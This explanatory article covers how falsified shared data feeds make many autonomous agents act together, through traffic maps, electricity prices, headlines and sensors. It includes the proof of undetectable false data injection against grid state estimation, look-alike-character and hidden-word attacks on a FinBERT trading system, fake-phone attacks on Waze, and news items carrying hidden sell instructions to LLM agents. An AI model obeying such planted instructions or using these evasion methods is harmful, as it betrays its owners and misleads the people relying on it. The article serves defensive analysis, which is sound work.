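# Manipulation of shared data feeds that drive coordinated autonomous AI agents

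## How one false value can move many agents

An attacker who falsifies a shared data feed can make the many automated systems that read it act together, without tampering with the systems themselves. A route planner, car charger or trading program that works as its maker intended will still do the wrong thing if the traffic map, electricity price or news item it relies on is wrong, and thousands of them will do so together if they rely on the same item.

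An agent here means software that acts on its inputs without a person approving each action. The word covers both a thermostat with a two-line rule and a system built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. A shared feed is a data stream that many agents read and act on, and its publisher is the body that issues it. The publisher usually gets the data from upstream sources such as sensors, phones or market bids.

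A mapping company collects positions from phones in passing cars, uses them to calculate the average speed on a stretch of road, and publishes a travel time. A delivery firm's route planner fetches that figure, compares it with the figure for another road, and sends a van down the road with the shorter time. Nobody checks the road itself between publication and the van's turn. If the figure was wrong when it was published, or became wrong on the way to the planner, the van takes the wrong road, and the planner's log shows only a correct comparison of two numbers.

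Simple controllers have worked this way for decades. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that groups of more advanced agents were still "relatively rare" but were already trading million-dollar assets. They expected such groups to spread to energy management and transport. One risk they list is that many agents could fail at once because they are alike.

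### Two roads and 1,000 vans

Suppose two roads, A and B, lead from a depot into a city, and each can carry 600 vans an hour. In the next hour, 1,000 vans need a route. If the traffic feed is accurate and updates as the roads fill, each van's planner picks the quicker road, and 500 vans take each. Now suppose the feed falsely reports that road A is clear. Although no van has been hacked, 900 vans take road A, 300 more than it can carry, while only 100 take road B, which has room for another 500.

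The two roads together could have carried 1,200 vans, which was enough for all of them, so the jam came from how the vans were split between the roads. Road A usually carried 500 vans, and its margin, the sudden change it could absorb before failing, was only 100 more, but the false report moved 400 vans onto it.

Four conditions had to hold for this to happen:

- The vans had a common input, the same false report.
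- Their planners had similar decision rules, so that the same report led to the same turn.
- They acted at the same moment, or at least within the same hour.
- They were using a shared resource with a limit.

A little algebra shows how each condition matters. Let N be the number of vans, r the share that read the false report, f the share of those readers who take road A (the follow-through rate), and T the number of hours over which the vans set out. If the vans that do not read the report split evenly, road A receives

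N × (r × f + (1 − r) / 2) / T

vans an hour. In the original example r is 1, f is 0.9 and T is 1, which gives 900. Changing one condition at a time gives the following.

| Change to the example | Vans an hour on road A | Over the limit by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 300 |
| Half the vans read a different, true feed | 700 | 100 |
| 60% of readers take road A, not 90% | 600 | 0 |
| The vans set out over 90 minutes, not 60 | 600 | 0 |
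| Road A can carry 800 vans an hour, not 600 | 900 | 100 |

Weakening any one condition reduces the overload, even if nobody detects that the report is false. But the conditions tend to occur together. A firm that buys one routing product for its whole fleet gets one feed, one decision rule and one update schedule.

### Coordination without communication

The 900 vans moved as if someone had coordinated them, though they exchanged no messages. Game theory describes how this can happen. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987), which develops an idea Aumann published in 1974, considers players who base their choices on a random event. Their choices are independent if each player spins a private roulette wheel, but if they all watch the same wheel, their choices move together without any communication between them. The shared event, together with whatever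 tells the players about it, is a correlation device.

One of Aumann's examples has two players who want to match but disagree about where. Matching on the first option pays them 2 and 1, matching on the second pays 1 and 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. A coin toss that both can see settles the matter: heads, both take the first option; tails, both take the second. Neither gains by defying the coin as long as the other follows it, and that is what makes the arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Formally, let f be the rule that turns the random event into one suggested action for each player, and hᵢ the payoff to player i. The rule is a correlated equilibrium if

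E hᵢ(f) ≥ E hᵢ(f₋ᵢ, gᵢ)

for every player i and every alternative gᵢ that i could adopt knowing only its own suggestion, while the others (f₋ᵢ) keep to theirs. E stands for the expected value.

A device can achieve more if it sends the players different messages. In the game of chicken, each player either yields or presses on. If both yield, they get 6 each; if only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7; if both press on, they get nothing. Aumann's device picks "both yield", "only the first yields" or "only the second yields" with equal chance, and sends each player only their own instruction. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or press on, so yielding is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and pressing on is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A player told to press on knows that the other will yield, so pressing on is worth 7 and yielding is worth 6. Both therefore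 obey, and each averages 5. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) shows, for a slightly larger version of this game, that both players can get at most about 4.67 each by randomizing independently.

The vans all saw the same public signal, like a coin flipped in front of everyone, and received no private suggestions. When a public map shows one road as clear, every planner has the same reason to take it. A service that assigned each van a road could deliberately split them up.

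Either kind of device depends on an honest central party. *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (2025) describes correlated equilibrium as relying on a trusted third-party mediator, a role that the publisher plays for a shared feed. Forges and Ray report that the vast majority of subjects in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to establish why. An agent with a fixed rule follows them because it is built to do so.

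The theory does not fully fit the van example. Aumann's players obey their signals because it benefits them. Any van stuck on road A would have done better on road B, so the 900 are not in equilibrium. They are there because their planners took the report as true and did not account for its other readers. In formal models, road users usually reason much more carefully. In *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (2022), they know how likely each signal is in each state of the roads, revise their estimates accordingly, and choose routes with the resulting traffic in mind. A falsified signal breaks the link between signals and road conditions that those estimates depend on.

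The effect of a planted signal can last when agents benefit from following it. *AI Agent Traps*, a survey by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues of attacks on agents through their surroundings, gives an example in which competing pricing programs use a manipulated index of public demand as a cue for keeping prices high, and none of the sellers has a reason to stop.

### Choices that lose value as more players make them

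The vans' choice between roads is what theorists now call a congestion game, a class that Rosenthal (1973) introduced in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*. In these games, a player's payoff depends on its own choice and on how many others make each choice, but not on who they are. Rosenthal proved that every such game has at least one stable outcome, in which no player gains by switching alone. With two identical roads and 1,000 vans, the stable outcome is 500 vans on each road.

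The outcome depends on whether the vans reconsider their routes one at a time or all at once. Suppose 900 vans are on road A and 100 are on road B, and the feed is now accurate. If the vans reconsider one at a time, each switch to road B helps the van that makes it, and the switching stops when each road has 500. If all 900 vans on road A reconsider at the same instant, they all see that road B is nearly empty and switch to it. Road B then has 1,000 vans, 400 over its limit, so the jam moves there even though the feed was accurate.

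The economist W. Brian Arthur based a well-known puzzle on the same difficulty. El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, is pleasant on a Thursday night unless more than 60 of its 100 regulars turn up, and each regular goes only if they expect it to be uncrowded. A forecast that everyone adopts proves wrong, since all the regulars go if it predicts an empty bar. Arthur concluded in *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem* (1994) that the regulars' expectations are forced to differ. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022), he explains how these differences keep attendance in check. If 70% of the forecasts in use predict a crowd, only about 30 people go, which discredits those forecasts and brings forecasts of low attendance back into use. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalized the puzzle in 1997 as the minority game, in which the players on the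 less popular side win.

The bar stays usable, then, because the regulars disagree, and a single forecast that they all obeyed would remove that disagreement. Even an accurate record of past attendance can reduce disagreement among LLM agents. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave recent attendance figures to groups of three or four agents competing for one or two places. Players flipping a coin weighted to the capacity would have overfilled the resource in 25.9% of rounds (three players, one place) or 31.25% (four players, two places). Groups of smaller models overfilled it in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger models in 72.5%. The runs differed in other ways too, so the gap is only weak evidence that model size matters. The groups were also tiny. Mori and Johnson attributed the overfilling to agents reasoning similarly about the same history.

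Mixing different models may not stop agents from overloading a shared resource. In a companion experiment, Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small models compete for between one and six places. When there were places for fewer than about half of them, a mixed population overloaded the resource more often than a baseline of players that all ran the same rule but acted independently, each flipping its own coin. The second of the four conditions therefore requires agents to turn the same input into the same action, and identical software with a private source of randomness does not meet it. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, also found that LLM agents sharing network capacity tended to cooperate if given the opportunity, though the result depended on the prompt and the model.

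### Compromised agents, compromised feeds and honest rushes

An outside observer can't tell why 900 vans are all on one road. There are three possible causes, and each needs a different repair.

An attacker may have compromised the agents by altering their code, stealing their credentials or slipping instructions into their input, so that they no longer pursue their owner's purpose. Repair then starts with the agents. With LLM agents, the distinction between compromising an agent and giving it false data is slightly less clear, because a text feed can carry commands as well as claims. A news item with hidden instructions to sell compromises an agent that obeys them, while a false report of a bankruptcy changes the facts the agent works from but not its purpose.

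That false report is an instance of the second cause, a compromised feed read by sound agents. Inspecting the agents reveals no fault, and restarting them doesn't help while the feed is still wrong. Franklin and colleagues cite demonstrations against navigation apps in which fake drivers reported false traffic to steer real drivers into a chokepoint. The fake drivers were Sybil identities, many invented participants controlled by one party. There is less evidence for LLM agents. The survey calls attacks on whole populations of agents a "more theoretical" threat, and its example of a crafted headline that sets off a mass sell-off is hypothetical. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Franklin made a stronger claim on X, writing that every type of trap in the survey has documented proof-of-concept attacks.

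The third cause is an accurate feed that still sets off a rush, as when all the vans switched to road B. Checking the data more carefully will not help, because there is no false value to find. Rushes with no attacker have already done damage. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) mentions crawlers that accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline while gathering training data from them.

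One event can also pass from the second cause to the third. If a false headline makes some trading agents sell, their selling lowers the price, and other agents that never saw the headline sell because the price fell. By then the price feed is accurate, and retracting the headline does not undo the trades. The later stage can happen fast, as it did in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices. Franklin and colleagues write that the crash began with one large automated sell order, and that trading algorithms reacting to the same prices and volumes then amplified the fall faster than people could respond.

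### Demand response

The most developed studies of this problem are about power grids. Most of them concern demand response, which means changing electricity use in response to a price or a message from a utility or an aggregator. An aggregator is a company that signs up many customers and sells their combined flexibility to the grid.

The practice exists because a grid has to match supply to use from moment to moment. Operators traditionally did this by turning power stations up and down, but it is often cheaper to shift some of the use, for example by charging cars at night or letting buildings warm up by a degree on a hot afternoon.

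Under a price scheme, the customer pays a rate that varies through the day, and an agent in the charger, thermostat or battery decides when the device runs. Under a message scheme, the utility or aggregator announces an event ("reduce use between five and seven") and customers or their devices respond, usually for a payment. Some contracts let the aggregator switch the equipment directly.

Each of the four conditions has a counterpart in demand response. The price or message is the common input. Chargers of the same make may all apply the same rule, such as "start when the price drops below a set level". Prices change on the hour or half-hour, so the chargers can respond at the same moment, and the local transformer and the grid's reserves can handle only a limited change in load. Even true prices can synchronize devices in this way. Demand response is worth paying for only if many devices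 respond promptly to one signal, so a scheme that works well already meets most of the conditions for harm.

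## Sorting inputs into informational signals and physical measurements

A car charger in a demand-response scheme can respond to a price or to the frequency of the grid's alternating current, which in Europe is nominally 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. The charger can measure the frequency at its own socket, but it has to receive the price in a message.

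Informational inputs are values or text that an agent receives because someone states them, such as prices, headlines, alerts and forecasts. Physical measurements are readings of quantities in the world, such as grid frequency. An attacker who gets into a price feed can mislead a million chargers with one false number. To manipulate the same chargers through their frequency readings, the attacker would have to tamper with every charger or disturb the grid itself.

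Many inputs fall somewhere in between. A published air temperature starts as a measurement and reaches most of its users as a statement.

### Three questions for each input

A reviewer can list everything that each kind of agent reads and ask three questions about each entry:

1. What makes it true? It could be a state of the world, the word of someone with the authority to set the value, an agreed formula, or an event that hasn't happened yet.
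2. What can the agent check it against? The best check is a second instrument that fails for different reasons and that a known physical law ties to the first.
3. Does the agents' own response change it? If so, the reviewer also needs to know how quickly, and whether the change leads the agents to stop or to carry on.

Grid frequency, read at the socket, is a physical measurement. It depends on the balance between supply and use, any other device on the same grid can check it, and the chargers' response shifts it within seconds. The next hour's retail price is an informational signal. It is whatever the supplier announces, no instrument can check it, and the chargers can't change it until the supplier publishes the next one, at the earliest. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (Nardelli and Kühnlenz, 2017) draws much the same distinction, describing frequency as a direct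 measure of the physical grid and price as a construction based on predictions of supply and demand over some period, generally an hour.

An input counts as a physical measurement if the agent reads it directly from the world, or receives it along with enough independent readings to expose an error. The reviewer should treat everything else as informational, even if a sensor originally produced it. The same quantity can therefore be a measurement for one agent and an informational signal for another. A thermostat that reads the temperature of its own room has a measurement. A thermostat that downloads the outdoor temperature from a weather service has an informational signal because it can't check the value, and the same is true of a charger that downloads the grid frequency from a website.

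The third question also helps show how long a false value can do harm. If chargers stop because of a false price, stopping does not correct the price, so they stay off until someone replaces it.

### How physics constrains measurements

Grid operators don't take each meter at its word. Their control centres combine the readings with a model of the grid in a calculation called state estimation, which Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, set out in its simplified linear form:

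z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, and x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid. In the linear model these are usually voltage angles, which express the timing of the voltage at each junction relative to the others. The matrix H follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, and it maps any state x to the readings that perfect meters would show. The term e is the meters' error.

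There are at least as many readings as unknowns, so the control centre looks for the state that fits them best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The weights in W give more precise meters more influence. The centre then calculates what the meters should have read in that state, Hx̂, and subtracts this from the actual readings, z, to get the residual, z − Hx̂. If the residual's size ‖z − Hx̂‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold τ, the centre infers that at least one reading is bad.

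In the simplest case, three equally good meters measure the same quantity. H is then a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average of their readings.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Overall size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 0, 1, −1 | 1.4 |
| 100, 101, 140 | 113.7 | −13.7, −12.7, 26.3 | 32.3 |
| 100, 140, 140 | 126.7 | −26.7, 13.3, 13.3 | 32.7 |
| 140, 141, 139 | 140 | 0, 1, −1 | 1.4 |

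Suppose each meter's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of about 2.4 then gives a false alarm in 5% of honest cases. The residuals for readings of 100, 101 and 140 far exceed it, and the third meter's is the largest. If an operator drops that meter and repeats the test, the remaining two readings pass.

When the meters read 100, 140 and 140, the test still raises an alarm. But if the true value is 100, the largest residual belongs to the only correct meter. Engineers call such errors interacting bad measurements, and they have developed more elaborate methods for choosing which readings to discard. Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that all of these methods still rely on the size of the residual to detect errors.

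In the last row, someone has added 40 to each of the original readings of 100, 101 and 99. The estimate is now wrong by 40, but the residuals are unchanged.

Physical laws also link the readings of meters that measure different quantities. Suppose one line brings 80 megawatts (MW) into a junction and two others carry away 30 MW and 50 MW. Ignoring losses, outgoing power must equal incoming power. If the first outgoing meter falsely reads 40 MW, the outgoing total is 90 MW and the readings no longer balance. The best fit spreads the 10 MW mismatch equally over the three meters, so the operator knows that one of them is wrong but not which one. If the incoming meter also falsely reads 90 MW, the readings balance again and no longer trigger an alarm.

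The general result is that an error leaves the residual unchanged if it has the form a = Hc, where c is any list of changes to the state. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) first presented it in a conference paper, also called *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*. The proof takes two lines. Putting z + Hc into the formula for the estimate gives

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

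and the new residual is therefore

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The false readings pass the test because it only checks whether the readings fit some possible state of the grid. When three meters measure one quantity, a false change of c = 40 in that quantity requires adding a = (40, 40, 40) to the readings. At the junction, c is an extra 10 MW on the first outgoing line, which adds 10 MW to two of the three meters.

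False data injection means replacing true readings with false ones before anyone uses them. Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find false readings that pass the consistency check. Here m is the number of meters and n is the number of quantities being estimated, so m − n is the number of redundant meters. With three meters on one quantity, m − n is 2, so the attacker needs all three, and one secure meter is enough to expose false readings from the other two. At the junction, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. An attacker may need far fewer meters than this in a large grid, because each reading depends on only a few nearby quantities. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, compromising 10 was enough in most cases to give one chosen state variable a chosen false value.

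The attack is harder in practice than in theory. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows H, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and which normally only the control centre has. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice an anomaly even when the residual is small. Because the measurements are physically related, an attacker has to make several false readings agree with each other, though agreement doesn't guarantee that the readings are true.

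### Why a price has no such equation

Suppose an electricity supplier sets its price for 6 p.m. at 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, but its customers' chargers receive a price of 3 cents. Measurements of voltage, flow and frequency can't show which price is correct, because the supplier could have chosen either one with the grid in exactly the same state. No H therefore maps the state of the grid to the price. The price is binding because the supplier states it and will bill customers accordingly.

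Checking a price against several sources doesn't help if they all copy one feed, because they also copy its errors. A charger could look up the price in three such apps, find 3 cents in each, and calculate residuals of zero even though the price is wrong. The residual test works with meters because their errors are independent, as the threshold calculation assumes.

Wholesale prices are a partial exception. An exchange calculates its price from bids and offers by a fixed rule, so an auditor with the full list of bids could repeat the calculation, but a charger doesn't have that list. Even the auditor could confirm only that the exchange had followed its rule, not that the bids were honest.

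The remaining checks are where the price came from, whether it is plausible, and whether it agrees with related data. A digital signature can establish the origin. A plausibility check compares the price with its usual range, and a related-data check might compare it with the price in a neighbouring region or the wind forecast. The last two checks involve judgement, and they can accept a false price or reject a true one. A false price of 15 cents instead of 30 could look normal for a windy evening. A true price of ten times the usual level could be rejected, and the chargers would then ignore it during the shortage it was supposed to relieve.

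### Authentic values that are false

Proof of origin establishes who issued a value and that nobody altered it in transit. The value can still be wrong if the publisher made a mistake or worked from false data. If a supplier misplaces a decimal point in a price, for example, the chargers receive an authentic price that misrepresents the market, yet customers may be entitled to pay it.

A weather station near Paris provides a documented example of a problem at the sensor. Météo-France, the French national weather service, runs the automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport, and pilots and air traffic controllers depend on its readings. In April 2026 the readings also settled bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris on Polymarket, an American platform where people bet on future events. On the evening of 15 April, after the day's warmth had begun to fade, the recorded temperature rose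 from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, reported winning bets of $14,000 on 6 April and $20,000 on 15 April.

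Météo-France inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Paris prosecutors opened a cybercrime inquiry on 4 May, according to the French gambling regulator, quoted in La Gazette France's *La France bloque l'accès au site de paris sur l'actualité Polymarket* (2026). Tampering is still only suspected, and Kennedy and colleagues described the exact cause as unconfirmed. But the data came from the official station, so a signature on them would have been valid.

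The meteorologist Ruben Hallali thought the most likely cause was a heating device near the sensor, the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reported in *Polymarket* (2026). If he is right, the thermometer correctly measured the air around it, and the reading was false only as a description of the weather at the airport. The drop in humidity fits this explanation, because warming air lowers its relative humidity. The station's temperature and humidity readings would then have been consistent with each other, much like those of the three meters that all rose by 40. Comparing the station with its neighbours was a better check, and ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reported that none of them had recorded a similar change.

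The answer to the first question also depends on who uses the temperature. For a pilot, the figure is true if it matches the air over the runway. The bets paid out on the maximum the station recorded, so for a bettor the record itself was decisive, like a supplier's announced price. Polymarket moved its Paris bets to another airport's station on 19 April but did not reverse the payouts. Critics objected that the bets still depended on a single provider.

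In Colorado, two farmers pleaded guilty over a scheme to defraud federal crop insurance that pays out when rainfall is low, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*. Between July 2016 and June 2017, members of the conspiracy covered or damaged rain gauges, some of them operated by the National Weather Service, so that less rain appeared to have fallen. Comparing neighbouring gauges is a weaker check here than it was in Paris, because a shower can soak one farm and miss the next, and a blocked gauge produces the same record as a dry week.

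Both cases involved payments based on a false record. Neither involved large numbers of machines reacting to the false value together, so the cases are evidence that false values can enter official data at the sensor, but not of how many agents would act on them.

### Forecasts, carbon figures and traffic speeds

Some other common inputs combine measurement with calculation or prediction, and the three questions divide them up as follows.

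| Input | What makes it true | Possible checks | Does the agents' response change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | The weather that follows | Other forecasts, past accuracy | No |
| Forecast of electricity demand | What customers then use | Other forecasts, past accuracy | Yes, and the response can make it wrong |
| Carbon intensity of electricity | Power station output and an agreed formula | Published output by station | Yes, usually slightly |
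| Crowd-sourced traffic speed | The movement of vehicles | Other vehicles, roadside counters | Yes, within minutes |

A forecast can't be checked against the event it predicts until that event happens. Agreement with other forecasts offers some reassurance, but less than their number suggests if they all start from the same observations or the same model. Checking the outcome later works for the weather but can mislead when acting on the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose a utility forecasts demand of 85 MW at 4 p.m. and 100 MW at 6 p.m., and batteries and chargers respond by moving 20 MW from 6 p.m. to 4 p.m. Demand is then 105 MW at 4 p.m. and 80 MW at 6 p.m. The utility made the forecast in good faith, but it was wrong for both hours, and the response to it created a higher peak than the one predicted. An investigator who looked only at the size of the error couldn't distinguish it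 from a planted forecast.

Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide released for each unit of electricity, and some agents use it to run devices when power is cleanest. A publisher usually calculates it from the output of different kinds of power station. If gas plants produce 600 MW at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour and wind farms produce 400 MW at zero, the average is 240 grams. The marginal figure, which covers only the next unit of demand, is 400 grams if gas would supply that unit. Each figure is correct by its own definition, so an agent has to know which one it has received.

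Physics constrains the power outputs in this calculation but not the fuel labels. The power stations' output has to match the electricity that customers use plus what the lines lose, so a false output figure may upset the balance. If someone records the gas plants as hydroelectric, the total is still 1,000 MW, but the published carbon intensity falls to roughly zero. A defender should therefore treat carbon intensity as informational even when accurate meters supply the underlying data.

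Traffic speeds look much more like measurements. Vehicles have an actual speed, and many phones report on the same stretch of road, so the publisher can compare them as a control centre compares meters. But some of the apparent drivers may be Sybil identities, whose reports all come from one party. A roadside counter helps because nobody can change its count by opening more accounts. The drivers' response can also help. If a false report of a clear road draws in enough real vehicles, their phones will report the jam. How soon the published speed becomes accurate again depends on how the publisher weighs the new reports against the false ones.

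### The objection that measurements synchronize devices too

Devices that respond to physical measurements rather than informational signals are not necessarily safe, as Germany's early rules for solar power show. The rules required every photovoltaic installation to shut down when it sensed a grid frequency of 50.2 Hz, as Nardelli and Kühnlenz recount from an earlier engineering study. A high frequency means too much supply, so the rule made sense for a single installation. But as solar power spread, it covered enough installations to remove up to 9 gigawatts at once, about the capacity of ten large thermal power stations. Nardelli and Kühnlenz write that such an abrupt loss would have led to cascading failures and a blackout in Europe.

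Suppose the grid has 2 GW too much supply and 9 GW of solar power disconnects. The grid is suddenly 7 GW short, even though every installation has read the frequency correctly and followed its rule.

Nardelli and Kühnlenz also simulated the effect with a simple electrical circuit, in which a power source feeds many appliances that can each switch a flexible load on or off. The circuit uses direct current, which has no frequency, so voltage is used instead to indicate the balance between supply and use. In the first experiment, each appliance postponed its next cycle when the voltage fell below 98% of normal. After one sudden drop, they all postponed together and the voltage shot up. They then came back together, which caused a deeper drop than the first, and the swings continued after the original disturbance had ended. The swings stopped when each appliance acted only with a certain probability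 or after a random delay, if the settings were well tuned.

In the second experiment, washing machines waited for a low price. Their internal expectations about the price slowly converged while it was high, and when a lower price appeared, many of them started at once and the voltage fell. A shared price thus led to the same kind of trouble as a shared physical signal. The model is very simple and is meant to expose the mechanism. It doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real grid.

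Real grids show at least traces of common timing. Nardelli and Kühnlenz averaged the German grid frequency for each second of the day over more than a year. Random deviations would have left the average close to 50 Hz all day, but it spiked at every full hour and, to a lesser extent, at every quarter-hour. These times match the trading intervals of the European electricity market, so a schedule set only by market rules was visible in a physical quantity.

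A false electricity price can have the same kind of indirect effect as the false headline among trading agents, because if it shifts enough load, it changes the frequency that other devices measure. Even after securing the price feed, a defender therefore needs to know which devices respond to frequency or voltage, and at what thresholds.

A defender can use the distinction between informational signals and physical measurements to work out how an attacker could set off a coordinated response, and what might reveal or limit it. Whether devices will act together depends instead on how similar their rules and timing are. All devices on a grid share the same frequency, for example, but it has no publisher for an attacker to compromise. Frequency also changes as the devices respond, for better or worse, while a false price stays the same whatever they do.

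A physical measurement can also serve as a check on an informational input. Nardelli and Kühnlenz tested this by repeating their second washing machine experiment with the same prices and starting conditions, but having each machine check the local voltage before it switched on. The voltage drops were much smaller. Both runs used genuine prices, so the experiment didn't test the check against false data, but the check doesn't depend on why the price is low. The machines do need to decide at slightly different times, so that later ones can detect the voltage drop and hold back. If they all check at the same instant, they will all measure a normal voltage and start together.

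## Finding where false data can enter a feed

A defender has five places to look for false data. A false price or headline can enter through the upstream source that supplies the data, the publisher that turns the data into a feed, or the relays and copies that carry the feed to agents. It can also enter through public contributions, which many publishers accept, or through the stores of saved text that language-model agents often search.

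| Entry point | Access an attacker needs | Agents it can reach | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream source | Physical access to a sensor, or a role in supplying data | All readers of the feed | Disagreement with neighbouring sources |
| Publisher's account or systems | A stolen login, or an insider | All readers of the feed | Login and editing records |
| Distribution | Control of a link, relay or cached copy | Readers behind that link | A mismatch between what the publisher sent and what agents received |
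| Public contributions | An ordinary account, often many | Depends on how the publisher weighs contributions | Groups of accounts that behave alike |
| Stores of text | Permission to edit the store, or a public page that it copies | Agents that look up the topic | The document itself, until someone deletes it |

An agent's own log seldom shows where a false value entered the feed, so an investigator has to compare records from several points along the way. Suppose chargers received a price of 3 cents when the supplier meant to charge 30. If the supplier's public archive shows 30 cents and an aggregator's copy shows 3, the error arose between the two. If the archive also shows 3 cents, the investigator has to check the supplier's internal records, or those of sources further upstream.

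### Upstream sources

The Colorado rain gauges, and probably the Paris thermometer, are upstream cases. Tampering with an outdoor instrument requires physical access but no password, so the publisher's login records will look normal.

The damage from a false reading depends on how the publisher uses it. If a forecaster averages readings from 100 weather stations, a 5 °C error at one of them moves the average by only 0.05 °C. If the forecaster passes on a single station's reading, the whole error reaches every agent.

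### The publisher's account: April 2013

An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can reach all its readers at once, under a name they trust. Shortly after 1 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The account had 1.9 million followers (O'Rourke, 2013, *Too Fast for the Market*). *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (MPR News, 2013) reported that, before the takeover, someone had sent phishing messages, which try to trick people into revealing passwords, to AP's corporate network.

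The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%. The broader S&P 500 lost more than $136 billion in value (Gambini, 2015, *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic*). Oil prices dipped, while gold and US government bonds rose (The Japan Times, 2013). AP disowned the message within minutes, and share prices regained their earlier level about four minutes after the low (The TRADE, *Don't make a hash of it!*).

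Readers had reason to doubt the tweet, since no other outlet had the story and, as The Conversation pointed out, its capital letters and use of Obama's first name departed from AP's normal style. But a program built to profit from a price gap lasting a fraction of a second rarely has time to check a source.

Commentators mostly inferred the role of such programs from the speed of the fall. Gambini described research by Tero Karppi, a professor at the University at Buffalo, that classed the crash as computer-based for that reason. Joe Saluzzi, a trader, told NPR's Jim Zarroli that high-speed trading programs were almost certainly responsible for the pace. Rogow (2013) wrote in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* that a program looking for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House" had set off the selling. Regulators had not yet identified the firm or firms involved,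 and traders thought a fairly small firm could have started the selling.

Programs therefore very likely started or accelerated the fall, but none of these accounts establishes what share of the $136 billion was due to them. Other programs, and people, could have sold because prices were falling, without having seen the tweet. Human traders may also have reacted to the tweet itself. Brown's personal blog post, *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, puts the start of the selling about two minutes after the tweet, which is long enough for a person to read it and act. Other accounts have the fall starting sooner.

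### Distribution

Someone who controls a relay between the publisher and the agents might alter a correct value, delay it, or replay an old one. How many agents this affects depends on where the relay sits. A home router serves one household, while an aggregator's server may pass prices to all its customers. The publisher may not notice, because its own copy is still correct.

Digital signatures help detect altered prices but not, by themselves, replayed or delayed ones. If a supplier signs every price and last night's price of 3 cents arrives again at 6 p.m., the signature is still valid. The charger can reject the message only if the signed text includes the hour the price applies to and the charger has a reliable clock. A delayed price is harder to interpret because the delay looks like an ordinary network fault, and the charger may keep using the last price it received.

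*Taking Over the Stock Market*, a 2020 study, assumed an attacker who could change the stream of market data that a high-speed trading bot reads. The changes were small enough to escape notice, and the attacker did not have to tailor them to one bot's prediction model. Tests on real stock data with three such models suggested that the risk was higher than people in the field had expected. This is worrying for defenders because one altered stream might mislead bots that use different models.

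Text can be altered in ways a person can't see. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's judgement of whether each headline was good or bad for a stock. They altered headlines on one day of a 14-month simulation that used real data. They assumed an attacker with no access to the trading system, who might be a rogue editor or someone who intercepts headlines on their way to the trader. Rizvani and colleagues considered tampering at a commercial news vendor possible but very unlikely.

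The first alteration replaced letters in a company's name with look-alike characters from another alphabet, so that the system would fail to connect the headline with the stock and the agent would in effect never receive the news. This worked 99% of the time against FinBERT, a language model for financial text. The second added hidden words that reversed the headline's tone, and FinBERT misjudged 67% of those headlines. Both kinds of headline looked the same as the original on screen, but comparing the underlying characters would have exposed them.

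Across the models Rizvani and colleagues tested, the one-day attack reduced annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points. The average loss was much smaller, about 3.5% of cumulative returns. One bad day can have a lasting effect because it changes which shares the system holds afterwards. The system still made a profit, so its owner might never have investigated the lower returns. The researchers also surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology, and the answers supported the study's assumptions, though the sample was small. The simulation measured one trader's losses and didn't test whether many traders reading the same altered headline would move the market.

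### Public contributions: fake cars on Waze

Some feeds depend on reports from the public, so an attacker can submit false data through an ordinary account. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested this on Waze, a navigation app with an estimated 50 million users in 2013, using software that imitated phones in moving cars.

One fake phone was enough to place a false accident or road closure on Waze's map at more than 50 test locations. The false event stayed on the map for about 30 minutes unless two users in a row reported that it wasn't there. One slow fake car on an empty road could also make the map show a traffic jam, and Waze then rerouted drivers if the detour looked quicker.

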